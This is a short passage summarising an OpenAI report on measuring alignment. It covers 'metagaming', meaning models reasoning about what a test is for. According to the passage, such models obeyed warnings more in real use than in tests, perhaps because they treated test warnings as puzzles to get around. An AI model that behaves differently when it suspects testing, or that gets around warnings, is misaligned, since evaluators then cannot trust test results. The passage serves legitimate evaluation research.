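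OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the opposite for models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks a model's interpretation of the test may help explain this. For example, a model might treat a warning as part of a puzzle that it is supposed to get around, whereas in real use it would obey. The models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so such tests can help show which of two models is safer, even when they give the wrong idea of how often either will misbehave.
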